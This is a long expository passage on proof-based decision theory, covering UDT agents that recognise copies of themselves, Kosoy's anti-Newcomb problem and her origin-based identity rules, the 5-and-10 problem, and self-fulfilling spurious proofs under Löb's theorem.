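Nesov's follow-up distinguishes what S can prove from what the agent has proved by the time it stops. Suppose A and `agent2` are ordinary programs that halt, with no oracle. S can then prove agent2() = A() by tracing both runs to the end and comparing the results. A can't use this proof, because it includes a trace of A's whole run, and A would have to find it during that run, before it acts. A needs a shorter proof that compares the programs without computing their output, for instance by showing that the translation from A to `agent2` preserves the result of every step.

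There is no general method for finding copies. Take any program H, and let K be the program that runs H and then returns 1. K returns the same value as `always_one` if and only if H halts. A procedure that could decide whether any two programs return the same value could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

A provability oracle doesn't remove the limit, because it only reports what S proves, and S doesn't prove every true equation between programs. Here is a predictor that an oracle agent can't recognise:

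```
def twin():
    if S_proves("0 = 1"):
        return 3 - A()
    else:
        return A()
```

Since the actions are 1 and 2, 3 − A() is the opposite of A's choice. If S is consistent, the first branch never runs and `twin` always agrees with A. But if S proved twin() = A(), it could also prove that the first branch never runs, and so that S doesn't prove 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent S can't prove this. An Omega that predicts with `twin` is therefore always right about A, but A can't prove it. S together with the axiom "S is consistent" proves twin() = A(), but one can write another `twin` that checks for proofs in this stronger system.

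### Near-copies and correlated agents

The agent can use any provable connection between its output and the payoff, so it doesn't always need an exact copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that takes the same action as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite action otherwise. With the payoffs given earlier, cooperating yields 0.8 · 2 + 0.2 · 0 = 1.6 on average and defecting 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. They present this as a difficulty for graphs, since a method that detects only perfect copies would miss the connection. If the opponent's code calls A and the world program computes the average payoff, a proof-searching agent can prove both figures and cooperate.

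The harder cases are agents that correlate with A without referring to it. Soares and Fallenstein mention those that act on an imperfect model of how the agent will behave. Suppose the opponent follows a simple rule based on how programs of A's type have behaved, and such rules match the program they face 80% of the time. The rule's code doesn't refer to A, so S can derive its output as a fixed value. If the rule cooperates, S proves that defecting brings 3 and cooperating 2. If it defects, S proves that defecting brings 1 and cooperating 0. The agent defects in both cases, without using the 80% figure. An evidential decision theorist who didn't know the rule's output would take the correlation into account and cooperate.

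Whether the agent has made a mistake depends on how the rule works. If the rule's output would be the same whatever program replaced A, defecting is the best action in the sense defined for fair problems. If the rule responds to features of A's code, a different program might have met a more cooperative opponent. But then the payoff depends on more than the action taken, so the problem isn't fair.

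Small differences between programs can also keep an agent from proving a connection that seems obvious. When two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Slepnev notes that each must be able to derive their equivalence by inspecting the whole program, a strong condition but one that a program can satisfy. If one player instead gets 2.1 for mutual cooperation while the other still gets 2, the agents maximize different quantities and no longer run the same computation. Slepnev says that they are then "back to square one". To predict what a proof-searching agent will do, S has to show that the agent's search won't also find a proof that another action yields more. According to Slepnev, this amounts to assuming that the agent's proof system is consistent, which S can't prove.

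One commenter in that discussion considered a different design, which acts as soon as it proves that one action has a higher payoff than the other. The commenter conjectured that an agent with this design would play correctly against near-copies of itself, such as versions with different wording or a different time limit, but gave no proof. Someone replied that the conjecture was very hard to believe.

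### A wrong description of oneself

Soares and Fallenstein's procedure takes two texts, one describing the environment and one describing the agent's algorithm. It doesn't check that the second text describes the program running the search. A mismatch could easily arise in the self-describing program shown earlier, which builds the text `me` from a template. If a programmer improves `decide` but forgets to change the copy in the template, `me` describes the old version of the agent.

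Suppose the old version, D, always returned 1, and the new version, A, faces the original Newcomb program U. The procedure goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, starting with 1,001,000, and returns the first action for which it finds a proof that the action leads to that payoff. Because it has the wrong description, it looks for proofs about D:

- For action 1, it needs a proof of "D() = 1 ⇒ U() = 1,001,000". D does return 1 and U never returns 1,001,000, so the implication is false and a sound S doesn't prove it.
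- For action 2, it needs a proof of "D() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,001,000". S can prove that D doesn't return 2, so it proves this implication vacuously.

A therefore returns 2, expecting $1,001,000, and gets $1,000.

With the correct description this couldn't happen. If S proved "A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,001,000" and A returned 2 as a result, the first half of the implication would be true and the second half false, so S would be unsound. This protection depends on the agent's action making the first half true, and returning 2 doesn't make "D() = 2" true. Slepnev gives a related warning in his post that his method explains what an agent could do only from that agent's own point of view. If agent A reasons about another agent B in the same way, it will "fail miserably". An agent with the wrong self-description is reasoning about another agent in this way.

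The described program has to return the same action as the program that runs the search, which is Nesov's condition that the definition be correct. The description doesn't have to match the agent's code character by character. If the only difference is a missing comment line, S can prove D() = A() and the agent chooses as it would with the exact text. The recursion theorem guarantees that the actions match for a program built as in its proof, but not for one edited afterwards.

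## When the agent's source code is the wrong identity

An agent with a correct description of itself can still lose money by recognising a copy of itself. When Omega used `agent2` to make its prediction, the agent earned $1,000,000 because it could prove that `agent2` gives the same answer as its own program. Vanessa Kosoy's *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015) describes a problem in which such a proof costs the agent $1,000. She concludes that source code doesn't contain enough information for an agent to define itself, and that it should use its origin, meaning the programmer or program that created it.

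### The anti-Newcomb problem

In Kosoy's "anti-Newcomb problem", Omega doesn't simulate the player. It simulates what a standard UDT agent would do in the player's place, whoever the player is, and fills the opaque box if that agent would take only the opaque box. With `udt` for the simulated agent, the world program is:

```
def U4():
    prediction = udt()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
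    choice = A()
    if choice == 1:
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

If the player A is itself the standard UDT agent, it can prove that udt() = A() because the programs are the same. It then proves that returning 1 yields $1,000,000 and returning 2 yields $1,000, as in Newcomb's problem, so it returns 1 and gets $1,000,000. If A is instead a program that always takes both boxes, Omega's simulation still returns 1, so the opaque box is full and A gets $1,001,000. A causal decision theory agent also takes both boxes and gets the same amount.

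This problem is fair in the sense defined earlier, since action 1 pays $1,000,000 and action 2 pays $1,001,000 whichever program plays. The UDT agent's proofs are also correct. They show that if the UDT algorithm returned 2, Omega's simulation would also return 2 and the agent would get $1,000. But the best action in a fair problem depends on what a different program would get in the same place, with Omega's simulation unchanged. In Newcomb's problem both calculations give $1,000 for taking both boxes, but here the first gives $1,000 for action 2 and the second gives $1,001,000.

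Kosoy later added a note that the problem wasn't new. The LessWrong user drnickbone had described it in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), with timeless decision theory (TDT) in place of UDT. In that version, Omega is known to be truthful and announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem and filled the opaque box only if that agent took one box. The loss can be much larger than $1,000. If the transparent box holds nearly $1,000,000, a player who takes both boxes gets almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

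Kosoy and drnickbone both noticed that such an agent would rewrite itself if it had the chance. Kosoy takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the usual form of UDT, but not as an argument for causal decision theory. It seemed paradoxical to drnickbone because TDT was supposed to make self-modification unnecessary.

Some commenters on drnickbone's post still thought the comparison was unfair. Every player except the TDT agent can work out that it isn't the simulated one, so the TDT agent lacks information because of what it is, whatever it does. A variant from the same discussion treats the two theories more evenly. Omega tosses a coin and simulates a causal decision theorist on heads and a TDT agent on tails. The causal agent takes both boxes and the TDT agent takes one, so the opaque box is full only on tails. A TDT player then gets $500,000 on average and a causal player $501,000.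 The TDT agent can't gain by switching, because Omega would then find an agent that takes both boxes either way, and every player would get at most $1,000. In reply, someone pointed out that the causal agent is also making a mistake, because if it took one box too, the opaque box would always be full and it would get $1,000,000.

### A different comment line

One proposed solution still identifies the agent by its code, but more precisely. Suppose two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, differ only in a comment line that contains the program's name, and Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Bob compares its code with Alice's and finds that it isn't the simulated program. Bob then predicts that Alice will take one box, takes both boxes itself, and gets $1,001,000.

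The difficulty is that Alice and Bob should still cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the comment line ought to make no difference. The commenter who proposed the escape argued that the two cases differ in which code each program examines. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob examine each other's code, so their situations are symmetric. In Omega's problem, the simulated Alice examines its own code, while Bob examines another program's.

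drnickbone was not convinced. Programs that can prove that their decisions aren't linked may end up cooperating only with exact clones. And the escape doesn't help Alice, so for every variant of TDT there is still a problem on which that variant does worse than the others. The proposal also puts a condition on Bob's code. If Bob's program ignores comment lines, S proves that Alice and Bob return the same value, and Bob takes one box. To take both, Bob has to use its name as information when it chooses.

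Kosoy later considered a similar escape for her theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, which also uses quining. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), she describes infra-Bayesianism as a way to analyse learning agents when one can't assume that the true environment is among their hypotheses. On quining, she says that more than one program can satisfy the same self-referential definition, so a theory defined this way can recommend several different things. The UDT program that Omega simulates loses to a causal agent, but another program that satisfies the same definition might do as well as that agent.

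### Six rules for locating the agent

In 2015 Kosoy preferred to change what the agent counts as itself. People who build an AI system know where it is, for example inside a robot. She saw no reason to let the system identify itself with another part of the world just because that part contains the same code.

P now stands for the precursor, a program that outputs another program, the successor. P() is the successor's code, and P()(x) is the successor's answer to the input x. E[U() | C] is the utility the agent expects supposing C, given its uncertainty about calculations it hasn't finished. The formulas below are reconstructed from Kosoy's verbal descriptions, so their notation may differ from hers.

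Rule 1 is standard UDT. On input x, the agent A finds the function f from inputs to outputs that maximises

E[U() | A(x′) = f(x′) for every input x′]

and returns f(x). A appears in its own definition by quining. This lets the agent take account of everything that depends on its algorithm, and in the anti-Newcomb problem that includes a simulation with no connection to the player except shared code.

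Rule 2 replaces the agent's output with the output of the precursor's program:

E[U() | P()(x′) = f(x′) for every input x′].

One commenter paraphrased the approach as working out which agent a UDT agent would design and then doing what that agent does. Kosoy agreed that this was about right. Rule 2 needs no quining, so it also suits agents that can't read their own source code, which apparently includes humans. If Omega simulates `udt`, supposing that P's program takes both boxes need not affect the agent's expectations about `udt`. The agent can then take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

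The rule runs into trouble when Omega simulates an agent that follows rule 2. Kosoy thinks the player should still take both boxes, for reasons we will come to. But the player may suspect that P's program itself follows rule 2. The supposition that this program takes one box is then evidence that Omega's simulation does too. Say the player gives this suspicion probability q on either supposition, and otherwise regards the two outputs as unrelated. Taking one box then looks better by 1,000,000q − 1,000 dollars, so the player takes one box if q is above one in a thousand. (If Omega actually runs P and uses the result, the problem is an ordinary Newcomb problem and Kosoy agrees that one box is correct.)

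Rule 3 removes this correlation. The agent supposes that the precursor output a lookup table, a program T[f] that contains all the answers of f and does no reasoning:

E[U() | P() = T[f]].

A table's output is no evidence about what an agent following rule 3 would return. But a table for 100-bit inputs needs about 10³⁰ rows, so it makes little sense to suppose that it runs on the agent's hardware. Kosoy notes that the search over all functions f in rule 1 is just as unrealistic.

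Rule 4 therefore searches over programs π instead of tables:

E[U() | P() = π].

The agent runs the best π on its input. However, the best program may be one that follows rule 4, which would start the same search again, and so on forever. Kosoy's modified rule, 4′, divides the available time into T₀ for the search and T₁ for running the winner:

E[U() | P() = W[π]],

where W[π] is a program that does nothing for T₀ and then runs π for T₁. The imagined program thus has no more time to use its input than the real one. Kosoy's complaint about rule 4′ is inefficiency, because the agent ignores its actual input throughout the search, as it does in standard UDT.

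Rule 5 starts from the input x that has arrived and compares only outputs y:

E[U() | P() is in C(x, y)].

C(x, y) is the set of programs that begin with the instruction "if the input is x, output y and stop". This takes less computation, but the supposition doesn't specify what the program does on other inputs, so Kosoy says that rule 5 fails a large class of problems. For instance, an agent using rule 5 can fail the earlier choice between $10 and $20 by taking $10 on heads because it expects that it would have taken $10 on tails.

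Rule 6 brings quining back to coordinate the agent's answers across inputs. The agent supposes that the precursor output the agent's own program with one instruction added at the start:

E[U() | P() = "if the input is x, output y and stop; otherwise run A"].

The agent can now reason about what it does on other inputs, because it knows that its own code handles them. Kosoy relies on the common claim that agents who reason about each other, even in different universes, can reach an outcome that none of them could improve on without making another worse off. If so, she argues, instances of one agent with the same utility function should reach such an outcome easily. But the formula doesn't guarantee it. In the $10 or $20 case, if the agent is confident that A chooses $10 on tails, its best answer on heads is still $10.

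An agent without access to its own code can't use rule 6 and must use rule 3, 4′ or 5 instead. Kosoy later came to think this was less of a problem than it seemed. A person guided by a decision theory can follow a procedure that obtains its own code by quining, without knowing the code of their own brain.

All the rules except the first need a model of the precursor, and a human programmer can't write a formal model of herself into an agent. Kosoy planned to use a generic precursor instead, defined by a formal description of the agent's hardware and Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that considers all computable hypotheses and favours simple ones. She was originally motivated by the thought that an actual AI system, with continuous streams of input and output, would have to take its hardware into account in a way like this, though she had no realistic counterpart of the anti-Newcomb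 problem in mind.

### When Omega simulates the correct theory

Kosoy uses "XDT" to mean the correct decision theory, whatever it turns out to be. She expects an XDT player to take both boxes if Omega simulates XDT. The simulated agent also takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and the player gets $1,000.

She defends this from the standpoint of the precursor, which knows that Omega will simulate XDT no matter which successor it builds. If XDT takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty, so a successor that takes both boxes gets $1,000 and one that takes only the opaque box gets nothing. No successor does better than XDT. The table gives the payoffs, assuming as Kosoy does that XDT takes both boxes in both problems.

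| Player | Omega simulates UDT | Omega simulates XDT |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| XDT | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Always takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

XDT has the highest payoff in each column, or ties for it. The commenter Manfred objected that UDT gets $1,000,000 when Omega simulates UDT, while XDT gets only $1,000 when Omega simulates XDT. An XDT player's decision determines what XDT does, and therefore what Omega's simulation does, so the player could have had the million. Kosoy replied that the problem pays $1,000 for taking both boxes and $0 for taking one, whoever the player is. Manfred answered that these payoffs already assume that the correct theory takes both boxes.

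Kosoy then said what she meant by "correct": it is the algorithm a rational precursor should build, the one that pays at least as much as any other it could build. Manfred accepted the definition but thought that Kosoy was looking for a fixed point where one should look for a maximum. To see the difference, let Omega simulate a theory T and leave open what T does:

- If T takes both boxes, a precursor that builds a T agent gets $1,000 and could not do better with any other agent.
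- If T takes only the opaque box, a precursor that builds a T agent gets $1,000,000 but could have had $1,001,000 with an agent that takes both.

Only the first theory passes Kosoy's test, but the second earns $999,000 more. Her test is the right one for a precursor that cannot influence which theory Omega simulates or what that theory recommends. Someone who is still deciding what T should recommend influences both the simulation and the player, so that person faces Newcomb's problem again. *Identity and quining in UDT* gives no argument for defining a correct theory from that precursor's standpoint.

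*Weird Random Newcomb Problem* separates the standpoint of a program from that of its programmer. Omega picks a program at random from a numbered collection that includes the player's, and tells the player both programs' numbers. The question is what the player should do if the numbers are equal, from each standpoint. To the program, the situation looks like Newcomb's problem, because Omega has run the program's code.

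### Can any theory escape?

Manfred also objected that Omega can do this to any algorithm, so a theory's failure on some problem is no evidence against it. Another commenter imagined a world where a proton beam destroys any computer that starts running a given algorithm. Kosoy replied that such a world is unfair, and that she was looking for a theory that is optimal on a reasonable class of problems, such as the fair ones.

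Kosoy conceded that the objection has a fair version. The agent chooses from a finite list, and Omega penalises it exactly when its choice matches XDT's. If XDT is deterministic, Omega always penalises it, while an agent that chooses anything else avoids the penalty. There is also a formal proof that every theory fails some fair problem. Kosoy's solution is to give agents random bits. If XDT picks each of n options with equal probability, every choice has a 1/n chance of matching it, so no other agent does better.

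A commenter, V_V, pointed out that Omega could predict the player's probabilities instead of the choice and penalise those. Kosoy answered that this doesn't help Omega if it announces which probabilities it will penalise, since the player can adopt others. In a harder case, Omega runs many copies of the player and many of XDT, and penalises a close match between the two. Her solution is for the precursor to give the agent a random "password" before Omega copies it. All the copies share the password, but Omega can't read it. When told that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor, she replied that the remaining class of problems still includes Newcomb's.

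The second example in drnickbone's *Problematic Problems for TDT* shows that random bits don't protect XDT in every fair problem. Omega works out which of ten boxes a TDT agent is least likely to take and puts $1,000,000 in it, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. The least likely box can't have a probability above 10%, so the TDT agent has at most a one in ten chance of getting the money. It reaches that maximum by choosing each box with equal probability, which creates a tie, so Omega puts the money in box 1. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1 for certain. XDT has the same disadvantage if Omega simulates XDT instead.

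### Copies with different origins

Quining lets an agent cooperate with copies of itself. One commenter expected Kosoy's agents to lose this ability, but Kosoy disagreed. If two XDT agents have symmetric precursors, supposing that one precursor produced a cooperator implies that the other did too, so the agents cooperate. An agent that follows rule 4′ can also cooperate with a standard UDT agent, because π can be a UDT agent. The other rules don't seem to have this property, so she counted it in favour of rule 4′.

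Kosoy thought it correct that agents with the same code but unrelated origins might not cooperate. Suppose that two programmers with nothing in common happen to write the same program, which cooperates with copies of itself, and that neither program can read the other's code. With the earlier payoffs, the first programmer gets 2, but would have gotten 3 by writing a program that defects, since the second program would have cooperated anyway. Kosoy remarks that even a precursor that follows UDT would not build a UDT agent in such a situation. The case is different if Omega made the second agent by copying the first or its precursor, because the precursor's decision then affects both agents.

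The drawback is that two unrelated precursors who both reason this way build two defectors and get 1 each. Wei Dai connected this to an older open problem. If most agents in the universe will follow UDT, they should be willing to cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma with a randomly chosen agent. Humans don't yet follow UDT, so they might gain by building agents that defect. Kosoy said that her rules recommend defection in a three-player version of this problem, where the other two players cooperate whatever program one submits.

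Dai gave the example of an AI system built by humans that meets one built by aliens, where each must decide whether to build up arms. Dai concluded that if both followed Kosoy's theory, the human-built system's choice would depend on how strongly it thought its designers' decisions were correlated with those of the alien designers. An agent identified by its origin therefore no longer has to find copies of its own program, but it has to judge which other precursors are like its own.

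### A precursor the agent can compute

Dai also raised a technical difficulty with rules 2 to 6. Under rule 1, the agent usually can't work out its own action before it acts, so it doesn't know which of its suppositions are false. But the precursor P has already run, and a successor with more computing power could run it again, see its output, and learn that nearly every supposition in rules 2 to 6 is false. We would then have to define the expected utility given something the agent knows to be false, which Dai had hoped a decision theory could avoid. Under rule 6, the difficulty arises even without running P if the agent knows that P wrote the code it obtains by quining.

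Kosoy made two suggestions. The first was that the successor should preserve, in some form, the precursor's uncertainty about its own output, which arises because the precursor can't simulate itself. She thought a theory would help if it could handle counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact in place of the coin, because the agent in that problem also has to take seriously a possibility it can rule out. The second was to compute the expectations with only as much computing power as the precursor had. The successor could use its remaining computing power to compare more options and, under rule 4′, to run the chosen program. She said she needed to think more about this.

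Manfred thought that Kosoy's rules left the central problem untouched, because nobody had a satisfactory account of what would follow if a program returned something it doesn't return. Fallenstein, agreeing with points made by Soares, asked Kosoy for fully specified models. Kosoy's expectations are conditional on logical statements, but she hadn't defined exactly what this means, so one could argue about what her agents would do but not prove it. In a complete model, one can prove theorems about an agent's choices or write a program that computes them, and one can see where a result depends on the assumption that a problem is fair. Fallenstein cited the work on modal UDT, a version of UDT written in the logic of provability, as an example. Another commenter argued for keeping quining because it makes that logic available, along with fast methods for calculating what agents do. Kosoy agreed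 that full specification was best and hoped to achieve it using an account of logical uncertainty based on complexity theory.

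## Choosing by proof, and bad choices that prove themselves

An agent that can prove what would follow from each of its actions still needs a rule for turning those proofs into a choice. Slepnev proposed one in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. His rule gives the right answer in Newcomb's problem, although one of the two implications the agent compares is vacuous. A small change to how the proof search stops can make the agent take the worse of two actions because of a valid proof.

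### The 2010 algorithm

The agent has the source code of U and of itself. It works as follows:

1. Go through every proof in S up to a fixed maximum length.
2. Write down each conclusion of the form "A() = a ⇒ U() = u".
3. Find the largest u on the list and return the action a that goes with it.

If the list is empty, Slepnev suggested that the agent return zero or a random action. The program always halts, even when the world contains two copies of it, because it checks only the finitely many proofs up to the limit and does so without running U or itself.

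In Newcomb's problem, S proves "A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,000" from the code of U alone. If both proofs are within the limit, the agent should return 1, but the list could also contain other implications, such as "A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000,000".

If S is sound, this can't happen, because an agent that acted on this implication would make it false. The implication with the largest u is always about the action the agent takes, so it can't be vacuous. The full argument is short:

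- Let a be the action that A returns and u the largest utility on the list. A() = a is true and S is sound, so U really does return u.
- The list contains 1,000,000 for action 1, so u is at least 1,000,000.
- U pays only 1,000 for action 2, so a must be 1.

We have used the soundness of S, so the agent can't repeat this argument in S and conclude that it will return 1.

One reader tried to add the agent's decision rule to the theory as an axiom. With our numbering of the actions, the axiom says that if "A() = a ⇒ U() = u" and "A() = b ⇒ U() = v" both hold and u is greater than v, then A does not return b. In Newcomb's problem, this implies that A doesn't return 2, so it returns 1. But then "A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000,000" holds vacuously, and the same axiom implies that A doesn't return 1 either. A reply pointed out this contradiction. Slepnev's program avoids the contradiction because it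 acts on implications it has proved, while the axiom applies to every true implication.

### What the length limit has to do

The limit on proof length must be high enough to admit the useful proofs. If the proof of "A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000" were too long, the list might contain only the utility of 1,000 for action 2, and the agent would take both boxes. One commenter suggested that the agent could do without complete proofs by collecting statements of the form "if X and A() = a, then U() = u", where X is an unproved assumption, and giving less weight to those with longer assumptions. Slepnev replied that X could be "false", which is very short and implies any utility.

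The limit must also exclude proofs of the agent's own action. Since A halts and returns 1, S can prove A() = 1 by tracing the whole run. This implies A() ≠ 2, and therefore "A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000,000". If the limit allowed that proof, the agent would return 2, but it returns 1. Raising the limit doesn't allow the proof either, because the agent then has more proofs to check, which makes the trace of its run longer.

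To avoid picking a limit, one could let the agent search until it has an implication for each action. The agent then compares the first utility it found for each action instead of the largest. The argument above then fails, because the agent may stop before it reaches the implication that would have given action 1 its 1,000,000. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* warns that such an agent might find a "silly" implication before the serious one and stop there. The agent's decision can then make the silly implication true.

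### The 5-and-10 problem

In the standard example, the agent can take $5 or $10, and U returns the amount it takes. We write these actions as A() = 5 and A() = 10. S easily proves "A() = 5 ⇒ U() = 5" and "A() = 10 ⇒ U() = 10", and an agent that finds these two proofs takes the $10.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, explains how the agent could end up taking the 5 instead. The derivation below omits one line that only restates its own assumption. Every line is a theorem of S, and an asterisk marks the steps that require knowing the order in which the agent finds proofs.

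1. A() = 5 ⇒ U() = 5, from the code of U.
2. □(A() = 5 ⇒ U() = 5), because S can check the proof of line 1.
3. (∗) The implication that A finds for the 5 is the one in line 1.
4. □(A() = 5) ⇒ □(A() ≠ 10), because A returns only one value.
5. □(A() = 5) ⇒ □(A() = 10 ⇒ U() = 0), because an implication with a refutable first half is provable.
6. (∗) □(A() = 5) ⇒ the implication that A finds for the 10 is "A() = 10 ⇒ U() = 0".
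7. □(A() = 5) ⇒ A() = 5, from lines 3 and 6, because the agent prefers 5 to 0.
8. A() = 5, from line 7 by Löb's theorem.

If S is sound, the agent takes the 5. S also proves that taking the 10 would yield 0, because this follows from line 8 the same way line 5 follows from its assumption.

Line 5 is the claim that a certain proof exists if S proves A() = 5. Line 6 is the claim that the agent's search reaches this proof before any proof of "A() = 10 ⇒ U() = u" with a different u, including the natural proof with u = 10. If S always allowed this step, it could also prove A() = 10 in the same way and would be inconsistent.

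To see a case where the marked steps do hold, give the agent a provability oracle and a fixed list of questions. For the 5, it first asks whether S proves that the outcome is 5. For the 10, it first asks whether S proves that the outcome is 0, then tries 5 and finally 10. It keeps the first utility that gets a "yes" for each action. This order is part of the agent's code, so S can prove lines 3 and 6, and the agent takes the 5. If we change the code so that it first asks whether the 10 pays 10, the answer is "yes" and the agent takes the 10. (Benson-Tilsen also proves a general theorem about search orders, which the next section covers.)

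The LessWrong post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* bases an objection on the gap between "provable" and "found first". If the agent stops at the first comparison it can prove, the Löbian argument needs S to prove that no contrary proof comes earlier, and the post's author sees no way to do that. If the agent instead looks only for the statement "the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 0", the argument works, but then the agent isn't trying to maximise anything, since it can only take the 5 or search forever. One reply called the problem a test that decision algorithms can pass, and said that an algorithm usually has to be changed before the test applies to it. The objection seems right about ordinary proof searches, where the order is too complicated for S to prove much about it. But the oracle agent above shows that an agent can fail without being built to find one statement, since it takes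 the 10 if its questions are asked in a different order.

### Nothing false was proved

When the agent takes the 5, every implication it has used is true, and its proofs contain no mistakes. It is also true that taking the 10 leads to 10, and S proves this too, but the agent stopped searching before it found that proof.

In 2010 a reader described an agent that loses 995 even though all its beliefs about its options are true. Slepnev answered that the difference between making true statements and making provable ones seemed to be "the heart of decision theory". The 5-and-10 problem shows that an agent can also choose badly when it relies on provable statements.

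The trouble comes from comparing the action the agent takes with one it doesn't take. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) contrasts Slepnev's agent with a design by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, which takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves some goal. Let the goal be a utility of at least 7. To take the 5, the agent would need a proof of "A() = 5 ⇒ U() ≥ 7". Taking the 5 would make this implication false, so a sound S has no such proof. An agent that looks for a good enough action in this way (a satisficer) therefore avoids the problem.

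Finding the best action is often impractical, but that doesn't make every realistic agent a satisficer. Fallenstein also considers a "meliorizer", which takes a fallback action unless it can prove within a time limit that some other action is better. Suppose the fallback is taking the 10. If the agent proves that taking the 5 implies a utility of 5 and taking the 10 implies a utility of 1, it takes the 5, and the second implication is vacuously true because the agent didn't take the 10. A meliorizer only has to improve on its fallback, but that still requires comparing two actions.

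### A valid proof from outside

Listing proofs until a useful one turns up is hopelessly slow. Slepnev had suggested in 2010 that a more realistic agent might accept proofs from elsewhere, for instance by reading books on game theory. In 2012 he showed what can go wrong. The agent in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* receives a proof P and checks it:

```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 1:
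        return 5
    else:
        return 10

def A(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
            A(Q()) = a ⇒ U() = u, and
            A(Q()) ≠ a ⇒ U() ≤ u:
        return a
    else:
        choose by some other method
```

Q is the program that supplies the proof. The agent accepts only a valid proof that one action yields a specific utility and that no other action yields more. The statement refers to A(Q()) because a proof P that spelled out A(P) would have to contain its own complete text and more.

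Let X be the statement "A(Q()) = 1 ⇒ U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 ⇒ U() ≤ 5". Let Q be the program that goes through all proofs in S until it finds a proof of X, and then returns that proof. X mentions Q and Q mentions X, which is possible by quining. Löb's theorem now guarantees that the proof exists:

1. Suppose S proves X. Then Q finds a proof of X and returns it.
2. A checks the proof, finds it valid, and returns 1.
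3. U returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is vacuously true, because A(Q()) is 1. So X is true.
4. These steps use only the code of the programs, so S proves □X ⇒ X.
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves X.

The supplier therefore finds its proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10. This derivation has no steps like the ones Benson-Tilsen marks. S doesn't have to establish where the proof of X comes in the search, because Q ignores everything else, including the natural proof that action 2 yields 10 and that nothing yields more.

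The same construction works for any other action, with that action's real payoff in place of 5. If there were a third action that destroyed the money and paid 0, a program like Q could supply a valid proof that the agent can't do better. Slepnev concludes that a source of proofs can be unsafe for an agent to use even if all the proofs are valid.

This can also happen without anyone intending it. Suppose U does a long calculation in its second branch before returning 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best has to include this calculation. The spurious proof for action 1 can leave it out, because that proof derives its claim about the second branch from the fact that the agent doesn't take action 2. A programmer might reasonably design the search to start with actions that are likely to have short proofs, and the agent would then take action 1. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead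 of 10, the agent might use the same spurious proof and happen to be right.

### Would a sensible agent reason this way?

A reader of *Decision Theory* (Abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018) asked why this should be hard to formalise, since a person can think about her own actions and still take the $10 without difficulty. Abram Demski answered that it is easy if you separate yourself from the world and think only about the external consequences. If you also reason about yourself, and know that you are the kind of person who takes the $10, it becomes hard to say what would happen if you took the $5. You might conclude that you would have to be blind. This absurd conclusion does no harm, because you take the $10 anyway. The agent in the 5-and-10 problem has an equally absurd belief about taking the $10, and that belief stops it from doing so.

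Demski agrees that a person would hardly end up in that position. An agent can get the separation that protects people by replacing the call to itself with each action in turn, but that method fails in the Newcomb problem where the predictor runs different code.

Another commenter, Shmi, thought an agent should examine its own algorithm, see which action it leads to, and stop there. This would not prevent the bad case, in which the agent examines its algorithm and correctly finds that it takes the 5. Nesov replied that an agent can also be built to do the opposite of what it has proved about itself, which is the idea behind the chicken rule.

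A third proposal, from the commenter Gurkenglas, was to keep the agent slightly uncertain about its own action by always giving each action at least an infinitesimal probability ε. Suppose the agent proved that taking the 5 pays 5 and taking the 10 pays 0. It would take the 5 with probability 1 − ε and expect 5 − 5ε, but its true expectation would be 5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε. The proof's conclusion would be false, so the spurious argument would fail.

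Garrabrant objected that the uncertainty has to be real. If the agent never takes the unlikely action, it has no good reason to be unsure. If it sometimes takes that action, it may do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. Taking the 10 at random can also have different results from taking it because it is better.

He also gave an example with a twin that has the same code and faces the same choice, where both get nothing if their choices differ. Let p be the agent's probability of taking the 10. The twins act alike, so one proof gives an expected payoff of 5 + 5p. A Löbian proof that the twin takes the 5 would give 5 − 5p. If both proofs exist and the agent falls back on the 5 whenever it has two conflicting formulas, both twins take the 5, as the Löbian proof requires. Gurkenglas answered that neither proof would be available, because the twins' random bits could differ. A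 similar idea had come up in the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, where the reply was that the agent's copies would need correlated random bits, which isn't very realistic in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Preferring short proofs

Spurious proofs often reason indirectly, through what the agent will do, so they might be recognisable by their length. Slepnev's example with the long calculation shows that trusting the shortest proof won't work. A reader of his 2011 post suggested a subtler test, which rejects P ⇒ Q if S has a shorter proof of "not P" or of Q by itself. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the details of proof order, which nobody knew how to reason about formally.

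Scott Garrabrant later conjectured that if the shortest proof of P ⇒ Q is much shorter than the shortest proof of P ⇒ not Q, then Q is what would really happen if P were true. The conjecture is informal, since nobody has a definition of "what would really happen", but it works well on the 5-and-10 problem. The proof that taking the 10 leads to 10 is short, while a proof that it leads to anything else must first show that the agent won't take the 10. It also isn't obvious how a spurious proof could make this test fail. Once S has refuted P, both P ⇒ Q and P ⇒ not Q follow almost immediately, so neither has a much shorter proof than the other.

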